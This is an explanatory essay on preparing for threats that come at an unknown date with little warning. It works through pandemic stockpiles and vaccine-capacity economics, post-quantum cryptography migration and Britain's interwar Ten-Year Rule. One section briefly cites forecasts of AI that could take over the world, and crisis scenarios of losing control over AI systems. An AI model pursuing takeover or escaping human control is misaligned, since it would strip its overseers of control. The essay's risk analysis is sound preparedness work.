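# Preparing for threats that arrive at an unknown time and with little warning

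## The problem: an unknown date and a short response window

A new pandemic virus is the standard example of a threat that arrives at an unknown time and leaves little time to respond once it is visible. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and COVID-19 emerged at the end of 2019. Nobody could have predicted those years, and in the recent cases health authorities had only weeks or a few months between the first reports abroad and widespread illness at home. Preparing for such a threat means paying for things that may sit idle for decades. Emergency planners and economists have long studied how to do this sensibly, and researchers on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have more recently taken up the same problem.

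### Four quantities

A planner who worries about the next virus has to estimate four different things.

The arrival rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance per year that the threat appears, given that it has not yet appeared. Five respiratory pandemics in about 108 years is a rate of a little under 5% a year. This figure is crude because it leaves out the mild influenza outbreak of 1977 and depends on the last century being a fair guide to the next few decades.

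The warning time runs from the first usable sign of the threat to the start of serious harm. A cluster of unusual pneumonia cases is of little use to a government until somebody establishes that the disease spreads between people. Chinese authorities reported the Wuhan cluster on 31 December 2019, and hospitals in northern Italy were filling by early March, so Italy had about two months of warning even if that report counts as a usable sign.

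A preparation's build time is the time from the decision to start it until it is usable. Different preparations for the same virus can have different build times. Scientists had the genome of the COVID-19 virus by 11 January 2020, and the British regulator authorized a vaccine about eleven months later, on 2 December. No earlier vaccine had been developed nearly as fast. A new factory or a trained corps of epidemiologists can take years.

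The response window is the period in which action can still prevent most of the harm. It often differs from the warning time. The window for containing an outbreak at its source closes while cases are still few, well before hospitals notice the outbreak. The window for vaccination stays open longer. COVID-19 vaccines arrived many months after serious harm had begun and still prevented a great many deaths.

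Even with good estimates of all four, a preparation may not fit the threat that comes. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that the plans still did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

Many serious threats do not combine an unknown date with a short response window. Rising seas and antibiotic resistance can be seen decades ahead, so a government can build its defenses as the harm grows. The year-2000 computer bug had an exact deadline, so programmers could count back from it and start in time. A large earthquake gives seconds of warning at best, so only protections already in place, such as reinforced buildings, do any good. The date of a pandemic is as uncertain as that of an earthquake, but there is some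 time between the alarm and the harm, so planners have to work out which preparations can wait for the alarm.

### The rule, with numbers

A preparation that takes longer than the warning time has to start before the warning. The most natural policy, which is to watch closely and act once the danger is clear, therefore works only for preparations that can be finished within the warning time.

Suppose a threat has a constant arrival rate of 5% a year, where arrival means the start of serious harm. Preparation takes three years, and the warning comes six months before arrival. With a constant arrival rate λ, the chance that the threat arrives within t years is 1 − e^(−λt). If an organization starts preparing now, the chance that the threat arrives before it finishes is 1 − e^(−0.05 × 3) = 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14%. If it waits for the warning, it finishes two and a half years after serious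 harm starts, regardless of the arrival date.

| Start of work | Work finished | Chance that the threat comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 3 | 14% |
| In 1 year | Year 4 | 18% |
| In 5 years | Year 8 | 33% |
| In 10 years | Year 13 | 48% |
| At the warning | 2.5 years after harm begins | Certain, if the threat ever comes |

Over fifty years, the threat has a 92% chance of coming at some point (1 − e^(−2.5)), so the condition "if the threat ever comes" will probably be met. Under a constant rate, an organization that has waited ten years without incident faces the same 14% chance over the next three years as it did at the start. If the rate itself is uncertain, a long quiet spell is some evidence that it is low. The 14% figure assumes that the 5% is the yearly chance of the harm. If it is instead the yearly chance of the first sign, the harm comes six months later, which shortens the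 exposed period to two and a half years and lowers the chance to about 12%.

Whether the preparation is worthwhile also depends on the size of the harm and the cost of staying ready, but the calculation does show the benefit of building faster. Cutting the build time from three years to one lowers the 14% to 5%. If the build takes just under six months, the organization can wait for the warning and still finish in time.

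An organization can often shorten its remaining build time enough to fit the response window by doing part of the work in advance. Suppose design, testing and permits take the first two and a half years and production takes the last six months. If the organization completes the first part now, its remaining build time is six months. It can then wait until the alarm to start production, but it will have no slack.

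The rule is too strict when harm builds up gradually. A vaccine that arrives halfway through a pandemic does not meet it but is still well worth having. The rule is appropriate when harm is sudden or irreversible.

### Encryption that quantum computers could break

Computer security faces this problem now. Much of the internet's traffic depends on public-key cryptography, methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography that let two strangers agree on a secret key or let a reader check a digital signature. These methods rely on mathematical problems that would take ordinary computers impossibly long to solve, but that a large enough quantum computer could solve quickly. No such machine exists yet, and it is uncertain when one will. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, uses different mathematics, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published standards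 for it in 2024. The build time here is the time needed to find and replace the old methods in every browser, bank, power station and satellite link.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, gave security planners a simple condition for when this work is late. Let x be the number of years for which secrets must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until an attacker can break the old encryption. There is trouble if

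x + y > z.

The x matters because an adversary can copy encrypted messages today and read them later. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order signed in June, cites this risk as one of its reasons. The law firm Skadden (2026) lists intelligence assets, health data and trade secrets among the material at risk before the machine exists. The last message sent under the old method leaves in year y and has to stay secret until year x + y. If the machine is built before then, an attacker who copied the message can read it while it still needs to be secret. The window for protecting a ten-year secret therefore closes ten years before the machine is built, and even a perfectly reliable warning can't protect messages that have already been copied.

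Under the inequality, the official deadlines look too late to protect long-lived secrets. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) reports that the June order requires US federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Counting from December 2026, y is four years for key establishment. Coker also reports warnings from Microsoft and other companies that a code-breaking quantum computer could appear within five years. If z is five, only secrets that need to stay private for a year or less are safe, and medical records must stay private for far longer.

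Signatures are a little easier. A forger generally needs the machine at the moment of forging, so x is close to zero and the comparison is between y and z, which are both five years here. The exception is equipment that nobody can update, which will keep accepting old signatures for as long as it stays in service.

Mosca's inequality treats z as a single number, but nobody knows its value. The earlier formula turns the inequality into a probability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rate is 5% a year, as in the virus example, that secrets must last ten years, and that migration takes four. The chance that an attacker can break the encryption within those 14 years is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 50%.

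Products with post-quantum key exchange are already shipping, but post-quantum signatures lag behind, according to *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026), an account of an October study by the research organization MITRE. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare aim to finish migrating to post-quantum cryptography in 2029. NIST wrote that the federal deadlines "leave little margin", Coker reports.

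Official timetables have been changing quickly. The federal deadline was 2035 until the June order. In late October NIST issued its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), which disallowed the old algorithms after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). Within six weeks NIST was reworking the timetable.

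The reason was a second route to the same harm. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency for making and breaking codes, and two other federal cyber offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The three agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted faster upgrades. Eight technology companies backed them the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). A day later NIST (2026) told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, also urged action, although its chief executive asked most users for "a measured approach".

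The companies' findings are not public. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the guesses, including the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's inference that the discovery may be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether z has shrunk a great deal or hardly at all.

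This is an incomplete test of the rule, since no public attack has followed and the length of the warning is unknown. But it supports the part about build time well. The migration still takes years, and the alarm could only speed up work that was already under way, on standards that already existed. An organization that waited for firm evidence before starting now has an ambiguous alarm and years of work ahead of it. Soghoian worries that such organizations will attempt a year-2000-style upgrade without the years of planning and testing, and take down important systems.

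### Three forms of preparation

The encryption case also shows that finishing one fixed product in advance may not be enough. At the end of November, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind the new standards. NIST remains confident in the standards, and Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers see no threat to cryptography in use, but Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Otto's account of the NSA advisory therefore emphasizes being able to replace any algorithm quickly.

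Preparations come in three forms, which differ in how much of the work is done before the alarm. A stockpile is a store of finished goods or results, such as masks in a warehouse or a tested algorithm that nobody has needed to deploy yet. Standing readiness means people, equipment and procedures kept working or on call so that they can act at once, such as a staffed laboratory or a team that knows everywhere a bank uses cryptography. Surge capacity is extra output that an organization can add after the alarm by converting or recruiting resources normally used for something else, as when a distillery makes hand sanitizer. Money can also be held back for later, but it can buy only what can be made or done in the time left.

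### Why advanced AI may have this shape

Many researchers think that advanced AI is a threat of the same kind. Its date is clearly uncertain. In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of such AI within five years at about 1 in 5, equivalent to an average arrival rate of 4.5% a year, which is close to the figure for pandemics. The rate implied by his forecast changes over time, averaging about 3.5% a year over the first three years and nearly 6% a year over the whole period up to the median.

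The claim that warning will be short needs its own support. Ord argues that the uncertainty probably will not resolve until events are already under way, when it will be too late for all but "the most knee-jerk responses".

Mengesha and colleagues in effect compared build time with warning time, using scenarios for four kinds of AI crisis: loss of control over AI systems, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each scenario, they asked whether a competent government could field a given capability in time without having specifically prepared it. For all but one of the 13 capabilities they rated, the answer was mostly no. Existing institutions did better against biological and cyber threats than against the other two. The study was a pilot covering 13 of the 65 capabilities on the team's list, and the ratings are the team's own judgments, so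 they show what informed people expect rather than how governments have performed.

Some of the disagreement is only about the date. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly come by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The warning could be short whichever of them is right, so a late median does not by itself make advanced AI a slow-onset threat.

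A more direct challenge is that the effects may build up gradually. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread through the economy over decades, as those of electricity did. That would leave time to build defenses as the harm grows. British risk planning also treats AI mainly as a gradual problem. Mengesha and colleagues note that the national register classes AI as a chronic driver of other risks rather than an acute risk, and that the assessment beneath it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. They regard this as a blind spot. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, the classification is reasonable for most AI harms, but a government that had planned only for gradual change could still respond too slowly to a single fast accident or attack.

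## What a year of readiness is worth, and why it often goes unpaid

A planner can compare build time with warning time to see which preparations have to start before the alarm. She still has to work out which of them are worth the money, when a threat with an arrival rate of 1% a year will probably not come during her career. For pandemics, a short calculation strongly favors paying. Governments have let such preparations lapse anyway, for reasons that have little to do with whether they are worth the money.

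### Paying by the year and paying once

L is the loss that a preparation would prevent if it were in working order when the threat arrived. L is smaller than the total harm, often much smaller, because no preparation prevents all of it.

The easier case is readiness that an organization buys by the year, such as a laboratory on an annual contract. In any one year the threat arrives with probability λ, so a year of readiness averts λL on average. It is worth buying when

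λL > c,

where c is the year's cost. With L at $100 billion and λ at 1%, a year is worth up to $1 billion. The discount rate plays no part, because the cost and the benefit fall in the same year.

A one-off preparation costs money today and pays off at an unknown date. Later benefits count for less, so a planner with discount rate r multiplies a benefit at time t by e^(−rt). The preparation may also decay, as drugs expire and plans go out of date. If it loses usefulness at a rate δ per year, a share e^(−δt) is left at time t. Under a constant arrival rate, the probability density of arrival at time t is λe^(−λt). Multiplying these together and adding up over all dates gives the value of the preparation:

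V = ∫₀^∞ L · λe^(−λt) · e^(−rt) · e^(−δt) dt = L · λ/(λ + r + δ).

With L at $100 billion, λ at 1%, r at 4% and no decay, V is one fifth of L, or $20 billion. With decay of 10% a year, V is one fifteenth of L, or about $6.7 billion. The fraction, λ/(λ + r + δ), would be the probability that the threat came first if discounting and decay were also random events, with yearly rates r and δ.

| Arrival rate | Value with no decay | Value with 10% decay |
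|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $11.1 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 1% | $20 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 2% | $33.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 5% | $55.6 billion | $26.3 billion |

Doubling the arrival rate doubles the value of a year of readiness but less than doubles the value of a one-off purchase. The formula also covers only one event. A preparation that could be reused in every later event would be worth λL/r, or $25 billion in the example without decay.

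Upkeep is worth the difference between $20 billion and $6.7 billion, or $13.3 billion. Suppose a yearly payment m stops the decay completely. Paying it until the event arrives costs m/(λ + r) in present value, which is 20m here, so it is worth paying up to about $670 million a year for upkeep. An organization that makes the purchase and then neglects it loses two thirds of the value it could have had.

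Most of the preparation's $20 billion value comes from the chance that the event arrives early. At an arrival rate of 1% a year, the event has only an 18% chance of arriving within 20 years, but those early arrivals account for 63% of the value. A planner who takes the common shortcut of treating the event as due in year 100, the average wait, ignores this chance and values the preparation at only $100 billion × e^(−4), or $1.8 billion.

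For a given average wait, uncertainty about the date makes preparing today more valuable. A planner who knew the date would still be better off, because she could leave the money invested and buy just in time. A low arrival rate together with discounting weakens the case for preparing. Yadav's claim in *Understanding the role of uncertainty in preparing for the unpredictable* that uncertainty about the date "significantly dilutes the investment case" is therefore not quite right, though it is probably an accurate description of how budget meetings go.

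### Antiviral drugs in Cambodia

Drake, Chalabi and Coker (2013), in *Buy now, saved later?*, measured how much the unknown date of an influenza pandemic matters when stockpiling antiviral drugs in Cambodia. They considered adding a million courses, enough for 7% of the population, to the 75,000 the country held. The drugs would go to hospital patients in a pandemic and lower their risk of death. The result was a cost per disability-adjusted life year (DALY) averted, where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost.

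The first analysis varied only the date of the pandemic, using the gaps between major pandemics over the past 300 years. The cost per DALY ranged from $112 to $3,599. Cambodia's GDP per head, a common if crude benchmark for whether a health purchase is worthwhile, was about $900, so the same stockpile could look worth buying or too expensive depending on when the pandemic came.

Then they drew random values for all six uncertain inputs 20,000 times. They deliberately gave the other inputs wide ranges, such as 0.1% to 5% for the share of people needing hospital care, so that the date would not seem important just because the other inputs varied little. The date and the discount rate still mattered most. A 1% increase in either raised the cost per DALY by slightly more than 2% on average, compared with about 1% for a similar change in most other inputs. Yet only seven of the 44 earlier economic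 evaluations in a review they checked had tested the date.

The 32-fold range is the spread of outcomes across possible pandemic dates. Planners don't know the date in advance, so they need the average over dates, and the study is less helpful there. Drake and colleagues averaged the cost per DALY over their simulations, which gave a mean of $28,375 and a median of $911. The mean is so much higher because a simulation with a mild or distant pandemic, in which the drugs avert almost nothing, produces an enormous ratio. Dividing the average cost by the average discounted benefit would avoid this problem. The study also left out the cost of replacing expired drugs. Yadav gives the shelf life as three to five years, so a stockpile kept for 66 years, the longest wait in the simulations, would need replacing more than a dozen times. Drake and colleagues presented the study as a stylized exercise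 to show which factors affect the result, not as advice to Cambodia.

It is often easier to work out how low λ could go before the purchase stopped being worthwhile than to estimate λ itself, and a decision can be safe even when that estimate is poor. *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic* (Balicer and colleagues, 2005) found that a stockpile of the antiviral oseltamivir saved the economy money as long as pandemics came more often than once in 80 years. It counted at least 31 pandemics in the previous 400 years. For Britain, *Cost-effectiveness of Antiviral Stockpiling and Near-Patient Testing for Potential Influenza Pandemic* (Siddiqui and Edmunds, 2008) found that the date of the pandemic affected the results but was unlikely to change the recommendation.

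### Vaccine factories for the next pandemic

*Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) provides the fullest estimate for a large program. It examines whether the world should build vaccine capacity before the next pandemic or wait until it starts.

They first had to estimate the arrival rate. Severe pandemics are so rare that a reliable count needs centuries of data, but antibiotics and other changes make the distant past a poor guide to how often epidemics happen now. Following earlier work by Marani and colleagues, they therefore estimated the relative frequency of large and small epidemics separately from the overall frequency. The relative frequency came from 476 epidemics since 1600, of which 271 had usable records of deaths and duration. The overall frequency came from the last 20 years of the data, seven of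 which had a detectable epidemic. Combining the two gives a pandemic at least as severe as COVID-19 about a 1% chance each year, or one in 105 years. (The figure of nearly 5% a year for respiratory pandemics includes much milder ones, such as that of 2009.) The method assumes that the ratio of large to small epidemics has stayed the same for four centuries, but modern medicine could have changed it in either direction.

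Glennerster and colleagues then estimated the losses, valuing each death at $1.3 million, a worldwide average. They used five past epidemics to estimate lost output and added the future earnings that pupils lose when schools close. The expected loss from all future pandemics came to $17.8 trillion in present value, equivalent to $712 billion a year. Deaths made up 73% of this loss.

Their program would build capacity to make 24 billion courses of vaccine a year. It would cost $60 billion up front and then $5 billion a year to replace the 8% of capacity that they assume wears out each year. With this capacity the world could vaccinate 70% of its people within six months, about seven months sooner than without it.

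They compared this with a status quo in which the world already responds fairly well. Once a pandemic begins, it builds as much capacity as supply chains allow and starts production before regulators approve the vaccines. They counted benefits only in the next pandemic at least half as severe as COVID-19, and their fitted curve puts the chance of one at about 1.5% a year. Compared with that status quo, the program has $539 billion more in expected benefits and $35 billion more in expected costs, for an expected net gain of $504 billion.

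The cost is surprisingly low for a program of this size. Some of the saving comes from buying less capacity in the middle of a pandemic, when it is expensive. Much of the rest depends on the assumption that drug companies would rent the plants between pandemics, covering 70% of their cost. If nobody rented them, the gain would still be large, at roughly $400 billion by the same formula.

| Change to one assumption | Gain over waiting |
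|---|---|
| None | $504 billion |
| Arrival probability halved | $293 billion |
| Arrival probability doubled | $749 billion |
| Vaccines can avert 30% of the harm instead of 50% | $288 billion |
| 20% of early capacity backs a successful vaccine, instead of 30% | $425 billion |
| Each death valued at $1 million | $399 billion |
| Discount rate of 6% instead of 4% | $328 billion |
| Discount rate of 2% | $1,045 billion |
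| No cap on severity short of human extinction | $1,255 billion |

Halving the arrival probability cuts the gain by 42%, a little less than half, as expected from the formula for a one-off purchase. Glennerster and colleagues also changed one assumption at a time until the program stopped being worthwhile. The arrival probability had to fall to a twentieth of their estimate, or about one such pandemic in 1,300 years.

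Each of these tests changes only one assumption. Multiplying the proportional reductions from the five pessimistic rows gives a rough estimate of the gain if all five applied at once, perhaps $50 billion to $75 billion. This suggests that the case for building the plants would still hold if several assumptions proved too optimistic. A greater risk is that a government builds the plants and then stops paying for upkeep. At 8% wear a year, 43% of the capacity would be left after ten years without maintenance.

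The program does not have to be global. If the United States alone built capacity in proportion to its size, it would gain $61 billion compared with waiting, or $183 per person. Brazil alone would gain $15 billion, or $70 per person. A country with its own capacity competes less for scarce supplies in a pandemic, which helps other countries and tempts them to free-ride. Without an agreement, the world will therefore build too little. But the temptation is weakest when nobody else is building, because the scramble for supplies is then worst, so a large country still has good reason to build when others do not.

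Companies will not pay for this readiness themselves, because a firm that kept a vaccine factory idle for decades could expect to collect very little of its value to society. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40, while Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the capacity to make one course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021.

### Uncertain rates, uncertain losses and quiet years

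All this depends on λ and L, and neither is well known. *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, reports newer modeling that puts the chance of a respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at about 20% per decade. That is an arrival rate of 2.2% a year, more than twice the estimate by Glennerster and colleagues for a similar event. For readiness bought by the year, a planner unsure which rate is right can use the average, because λL is proportional to λ. For a one-off purchase, averaging the rates slightly overstates the value, because each increase in λ adds less value than the last.

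The losses are harder to estimate. In the fitted distribution of severity, the chance of an extreme epidemic falls off so slowly that, without an upper limit, the average severity would be infinite. Any finite estimate therefore depends on the limit chosen. Glennerster and colleagues used the highest credible death toll for the 1918 influenza. Raising the limit to human extinction roughly doubles the expected yearly loss, from $712 billion to about $1.5 trillion. No record can settle where the limit belongs, so the $712 billion is better read as a cautious figure than as a measurement. Most of the uncertainty is on the side of larger losses.

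Planners abandon the assumption of a constant arrival rate more readily than any other, usually after some years in which nothing happens. Quiet years do justify lowering the estimated rate, λ, but only by a specific amount. If k events occurred in n years, the estimate is k/n, and after T further quiet years it becomes k/(n + T). (This is exact when a gamma distribution, a standard choice for unknown rates, describes the planner's uncertainty.) Five respiratory pandemics in 108 years gives 4.6% a year. Ten quiet years would lower that to 5/118, or 4.2%, and halving it would take 108 quiet years. One quiet decade is therefore not enough evidence to justify a health ministry halving its preparedness budget.

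When there is little historical data on a threat, though, quiet years should lower the estimate of its probability. If a planner's estimate of 5% a year rests on the equivalent of one event in 20 years, a decade without an event should bring it down to 3.3%, and a budget cut of a third could be reasonable.

Quiet years can also push the estimate up. Drake and colleagues remark that each year without a pandemic brings the next one closer and makes readiness more worthwhile, just as interest in it wanes. This is false if pandemics arrive at a constant rate, because the expected wait never shortens. It does hold under the main assumption in their simulations, that the pandemic will come between 14 and 66 years from now, with every date equally likely. If year 60 arrives without one, it has to come within six years. They doubt that chance mutation at a steady rate fully explains how pandemics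 begin, because social and ecological conditions also matter. That is a reason to expect the rate to change over time, but not necessarily to rise. The rate clearly does rise for a threat like a code-breaking quantum computer, because engineers make progress during the quiet years.

### Why governments stop paying

Voters give politicians little reason to maintain readiness. The best-known evidence is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009), which combined county data on federal spending and disaster damage with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, covering all 3,141 US counties. It separated relief spending, mostly direct payments to people after a disaster, from preparedness spending, such as flood protection and firefighter training. The president's party gained votes where relief spending rose, but preparedness spending in the three years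 before an election made no difference to its vote on average. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

They suggest several explanations. Relief goes to particular people, who know they have received it, while a levee protects everyone a little. Reporters cover rescues more than drainage works. Another president may be in office by the time a preparation prevents a flood, and voters cannot see the flood it prevented. Voters may also be impatient, but impatience alone cannot explain much, because more than $7 of the $15 arrives within a single election cycle.

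The study is observational. It compares each county with itself over time, which removes fixed differences between counties, but a president might still send preparedness money to places where he was already losing ground, and this would hide a real reward from voters. The $15 is an average over mostly familiar hazards such as floods and storms. Voters have even less experience by which to judge preparation for a threat that comes once in several generations, so the incentive to prepare is presumably weaker.

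Public health officials call the resulting pattern the cycle of panic and neglect. Funding rises quickly after an outbreak and falls as memories fade. Sharma and colleagues attribute the neglect to tight budgets, underestimated risk, the difficulty of preparing for something hypothetical, and the poor return that any one country gets on a global good. They think COVID-19 worsened the neglect, because fatigue with public health measures turned into active resistance in many societies. The popular belief that such a pandemic comes once a century also encourages people to relax, though even a 1% chance each year was enough to justify the vaccine program. Glennerster and colleagues noted in 2023 that owners were already shutting down or converting some of the mRNA vaccine capacity built for COVID-19, when a yearly fee could have kept it available.

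The panic half of the cycle wastes money too. Spending after an outbreak tends to go toward protection against the same threat. Sharma and colleagues warn against concentrating on coronaviruses because expected losses from influenza are roughly twice as high in their model.

### Britain's Ten-Year Rule

Between the wars, Britain made neglect of readiness official policy. The First World War had raised its debt from about 25% of national income to about 135%, according to Duncan Weldon's essay *The fourth arm of defence* (Engelsberg Ideas). Interest alone cost more than £300 million a year for most of the 1920s. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that he could make large cuts only in armaments. In August 1919 the government therefore told the armed services to budget on the assumption that the empire "will not be engaged in any great war" for ten years. Britain could then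 manage with a skeleton force, an adequate navy and some means of colonial policing, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Ten-Year Rule for Defense Planning* (2001).

An assumption with an end date does limited damage. By 1926 the original ten years had three left to run, so it was already time to start any shipbuilding program that took five years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, removed the end date. He persuaded the Committee of Imperial Defence, the main military planning body, that the services should always assume no major war for the next ten years, unless the Foreign Office or the military chiefs advised otherwise. However long this rule lasted, preparations that took less than ten years would never need to start. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, raised a similar objection when the committee considered the change, warning that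 it would be dangerous for Britain to be nine and a half years away from being prepared.

Historians have nevertheless found much to defend in the rule. Its forecast was correct for most of its life, because Britain did not go to war until September 1939 and every ten-year assumption made before September 1929 therefore came true. John Ferris argued in the 1980s that the rule did little to shape military policy before 1924. Britain was also stronger than critics later claimed. Prospect's *Myths of appeasement* points out that in 1935 the Royal Navy had six aircraft carriers, while Japan and the United States had four each. *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, a London School of Economics thesis, adds that officials had watched ordinary firms mass-produce weapons during the First World War, so they saw less need to keep specialist arms makers in business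 and in effect relied on surge capacity.

Obsolescence further strengthens the case for waiting. Postan (1952), in *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of Britain's official war history, records that even in 1934 and 1935 the Air Staff did not want large numbers of new aircraft, because fast all-metal monoplanes were on the way. In the formula, δ was high and λ was low, so aircraft bought in 1925 would have been worth very little by 1939. Saving money on equipment that will soon be out of date is one of the better reasons to wait.

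This is a persuasive account of the 1920s. It is less persuasive about the rolling version of the rule, which rested on a false forecast in its last two years, when officials had no occasion to discover the error. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan's attacks in China, but added that this did not justify more spending "without regard to the very serious financial and economic situation". Rearmament was slow. The services and the government began discussing a serious expansion in 1934. The Cabinet approved the first substantial one for the air force in February 1936, with more than 8,000 aircraft to be delivered over three years. After two years, the factories had delivered 4,500, but about 3,000 of those were from older orders and were not the most advanced types. In September 1938, during the Munich crisis, only six of the 26 fighter squadrons defending Britain had the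 most modern fighters. A year later, 26 of 39 did.

Britain went to war seven and a half years after dropping the rule, and was still barely ready. The rule was only partly to blame. Postan attributes the delay to the Depression, fear of disrupting ordinary trade, and a belief until late 1938 that a display of strength would be enough to deter Germany. Treasury ministers also argued, with some force, that sound finances were a "fourth arm" of defense in a long war. But years of low spending had left the services with more to rebuild when the warning came, which made their build time longer.

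### Keeping the money flowing

The most direct remedy is to stop deciding the funding every year. A legislature can approve several years of money at once or sign a long contract for capacity. The United States tried this in 2004 with Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy drugs and vaccines against biological and other attacks. It gave manufacturers a reason to develop products that had no other customer. But Congress moved some of the money to other purposes, and when the ten years ended the program went back to annual votes. A multi-year fund can outlast an election or two, but a legislature that loses interest can still divert the money or decline to renew it.

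Another approach is to make readiness useful in quiet years. If a preparation brings an everyday benefit b each year, it is worth paying for when λL + b > c, and voters can see b. Sharma and colleagues recommend such dual-purpose investments, such as better ventilation. The rented vaccine plants work the same way, and regular production also shows that the plants function. Reserve capacity that exists only in a contract may fail. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the American manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions had a reserve contract but could not deliver Johnson & Johnson's vaccine as agreed, because of contamination. But a busy factory may not be free in an emergency. Very few plants making childhood vaccines switched to COVID-19 vaccines, because health authorities did not want to give up the routine ones.

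Sharma and colleagues also want governments to arrange emergency financing in advance, with clear triggers for releasing it. This avoids weeks of bargaining after the alarm, but it does not shorten build times.

Long commitments also keep money going to things that no longer make sense. For this reason, Glennerster and colleagues would spread their capacity over several vaccine technologies and contract for capacity rather than particular doses. A contract that fixes the product as well as the budget is much riskier. For example, a ten-year commitment to buy biplanes would have been of little use to the Air Staff in 1934.

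## Stockpiles: storing finished answers

A stockpile is the only preparation that leaves nothing to make once the alarm comes. The US government keeps containers of nerve-agent antidote, called CHEMPACKs, in secure places around the country. More than 90% of Americans live within an hour of one, according to the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) from ASPR, the part of the US health department that runs the national stockpile. Nerve agents can kill within minutes, so antidote made after an attack would arrive too late.

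This speed requires somebody to choose the product and the quantity years ahead. The product may expire before the threat arrives, run short, or not work against the threat that comes. Stored research results carry similar risks, though they go out of date rather than expire.

### How much to store

The standard rule for sizing a stock takes its name from a newsvendor, who has to buy the morning's papers before knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and every paper too few is a lost sale. The seller should keep adding copies as long as the chance of selling the next one, times what the sale brings in, exceeds what the copy costs. For an emergency stock, the shelf life takes the place of the day. A planner should add another unit while

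(chance that an emergency will use it within its shelf life) × (its value when used) > (its cost).

Suppose a unit costs $10, lasts ten years and is worth $200 in an emergency, and emergencies arrive at a rate of 1% a year. A unit is worth buying if the chance of using it is at least $10/$200, or 5%. The chance of any emergency within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, so the first unit is worth buying because any emergency would use it. The millionth unit is used only in an emergency that needs at least a million. For that unit to reach the 5% cut-off, at least 5/9.5 of emergencies, or about 53%, have to be that big. The planner therefore stops at the quantity that 53% of emergencies would exceed. This stock fully covers the smaller 47% of emergencies and meets only part of the need in larger ones.

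| Change to the example | Cut-off | Chance of an emergency within the shelf life | Emergencies fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9.5% | Smallest 47% |
| Shelf life of 5 years | 5% | 4.9% | None: buy nothing |
| Shelf life of 20 years | 5% | 18.1% | Smallest 72% |
| Value of $1,000 when used | 1% | 9.5% | Smallest 89% |

These figures leave out storage costs and discounting. At the 4% discount rate used earlier, the original stock would cover only the smallest 36% of emergencies.

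For most goods, stockpiles alone cannot sensibly cover the largest emergencies. A unit that only the largest 1% of emergencies would use has less than one chance in a thousand of being useful before it expires, so a $10 item would have to be worth about $10,500 when used to justify stocking it. Some items are worth that much. If every hundred doses of a drug prevent one death, and a death is counted as $1.3 million, as in the vaccine-factory study, each dose is worth $13,000. Most bulk supplies, such as gowns and gloves, are worth far less. In a larger emergency, a unit's value may rise because nothing is left to buy, or fall because the patients who need the drug also need beds and nurses that have run out.

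### The masks that nobody replaced

The United States built its Strategic National Stockpile for a different kind of emergency from the one it faced in 2020. Congress created it in 1999 to hold drugs and vaccines for use after a terrorist attack or similar crisis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The State of U.S. Strategic Stockpiles*. Robert Kadlec, who took charge of federal health preparedness in 2017, acknowledged that he arrived focused on a bioterrorist attack. Spending was consistent with that focus. The congressional watchdog GAO found that the health department committed nearly $5 billion to drugs, vaccines and similar products for the stockpile from 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 money. Three quarters of it went to products against smallpox and anthrax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile*.

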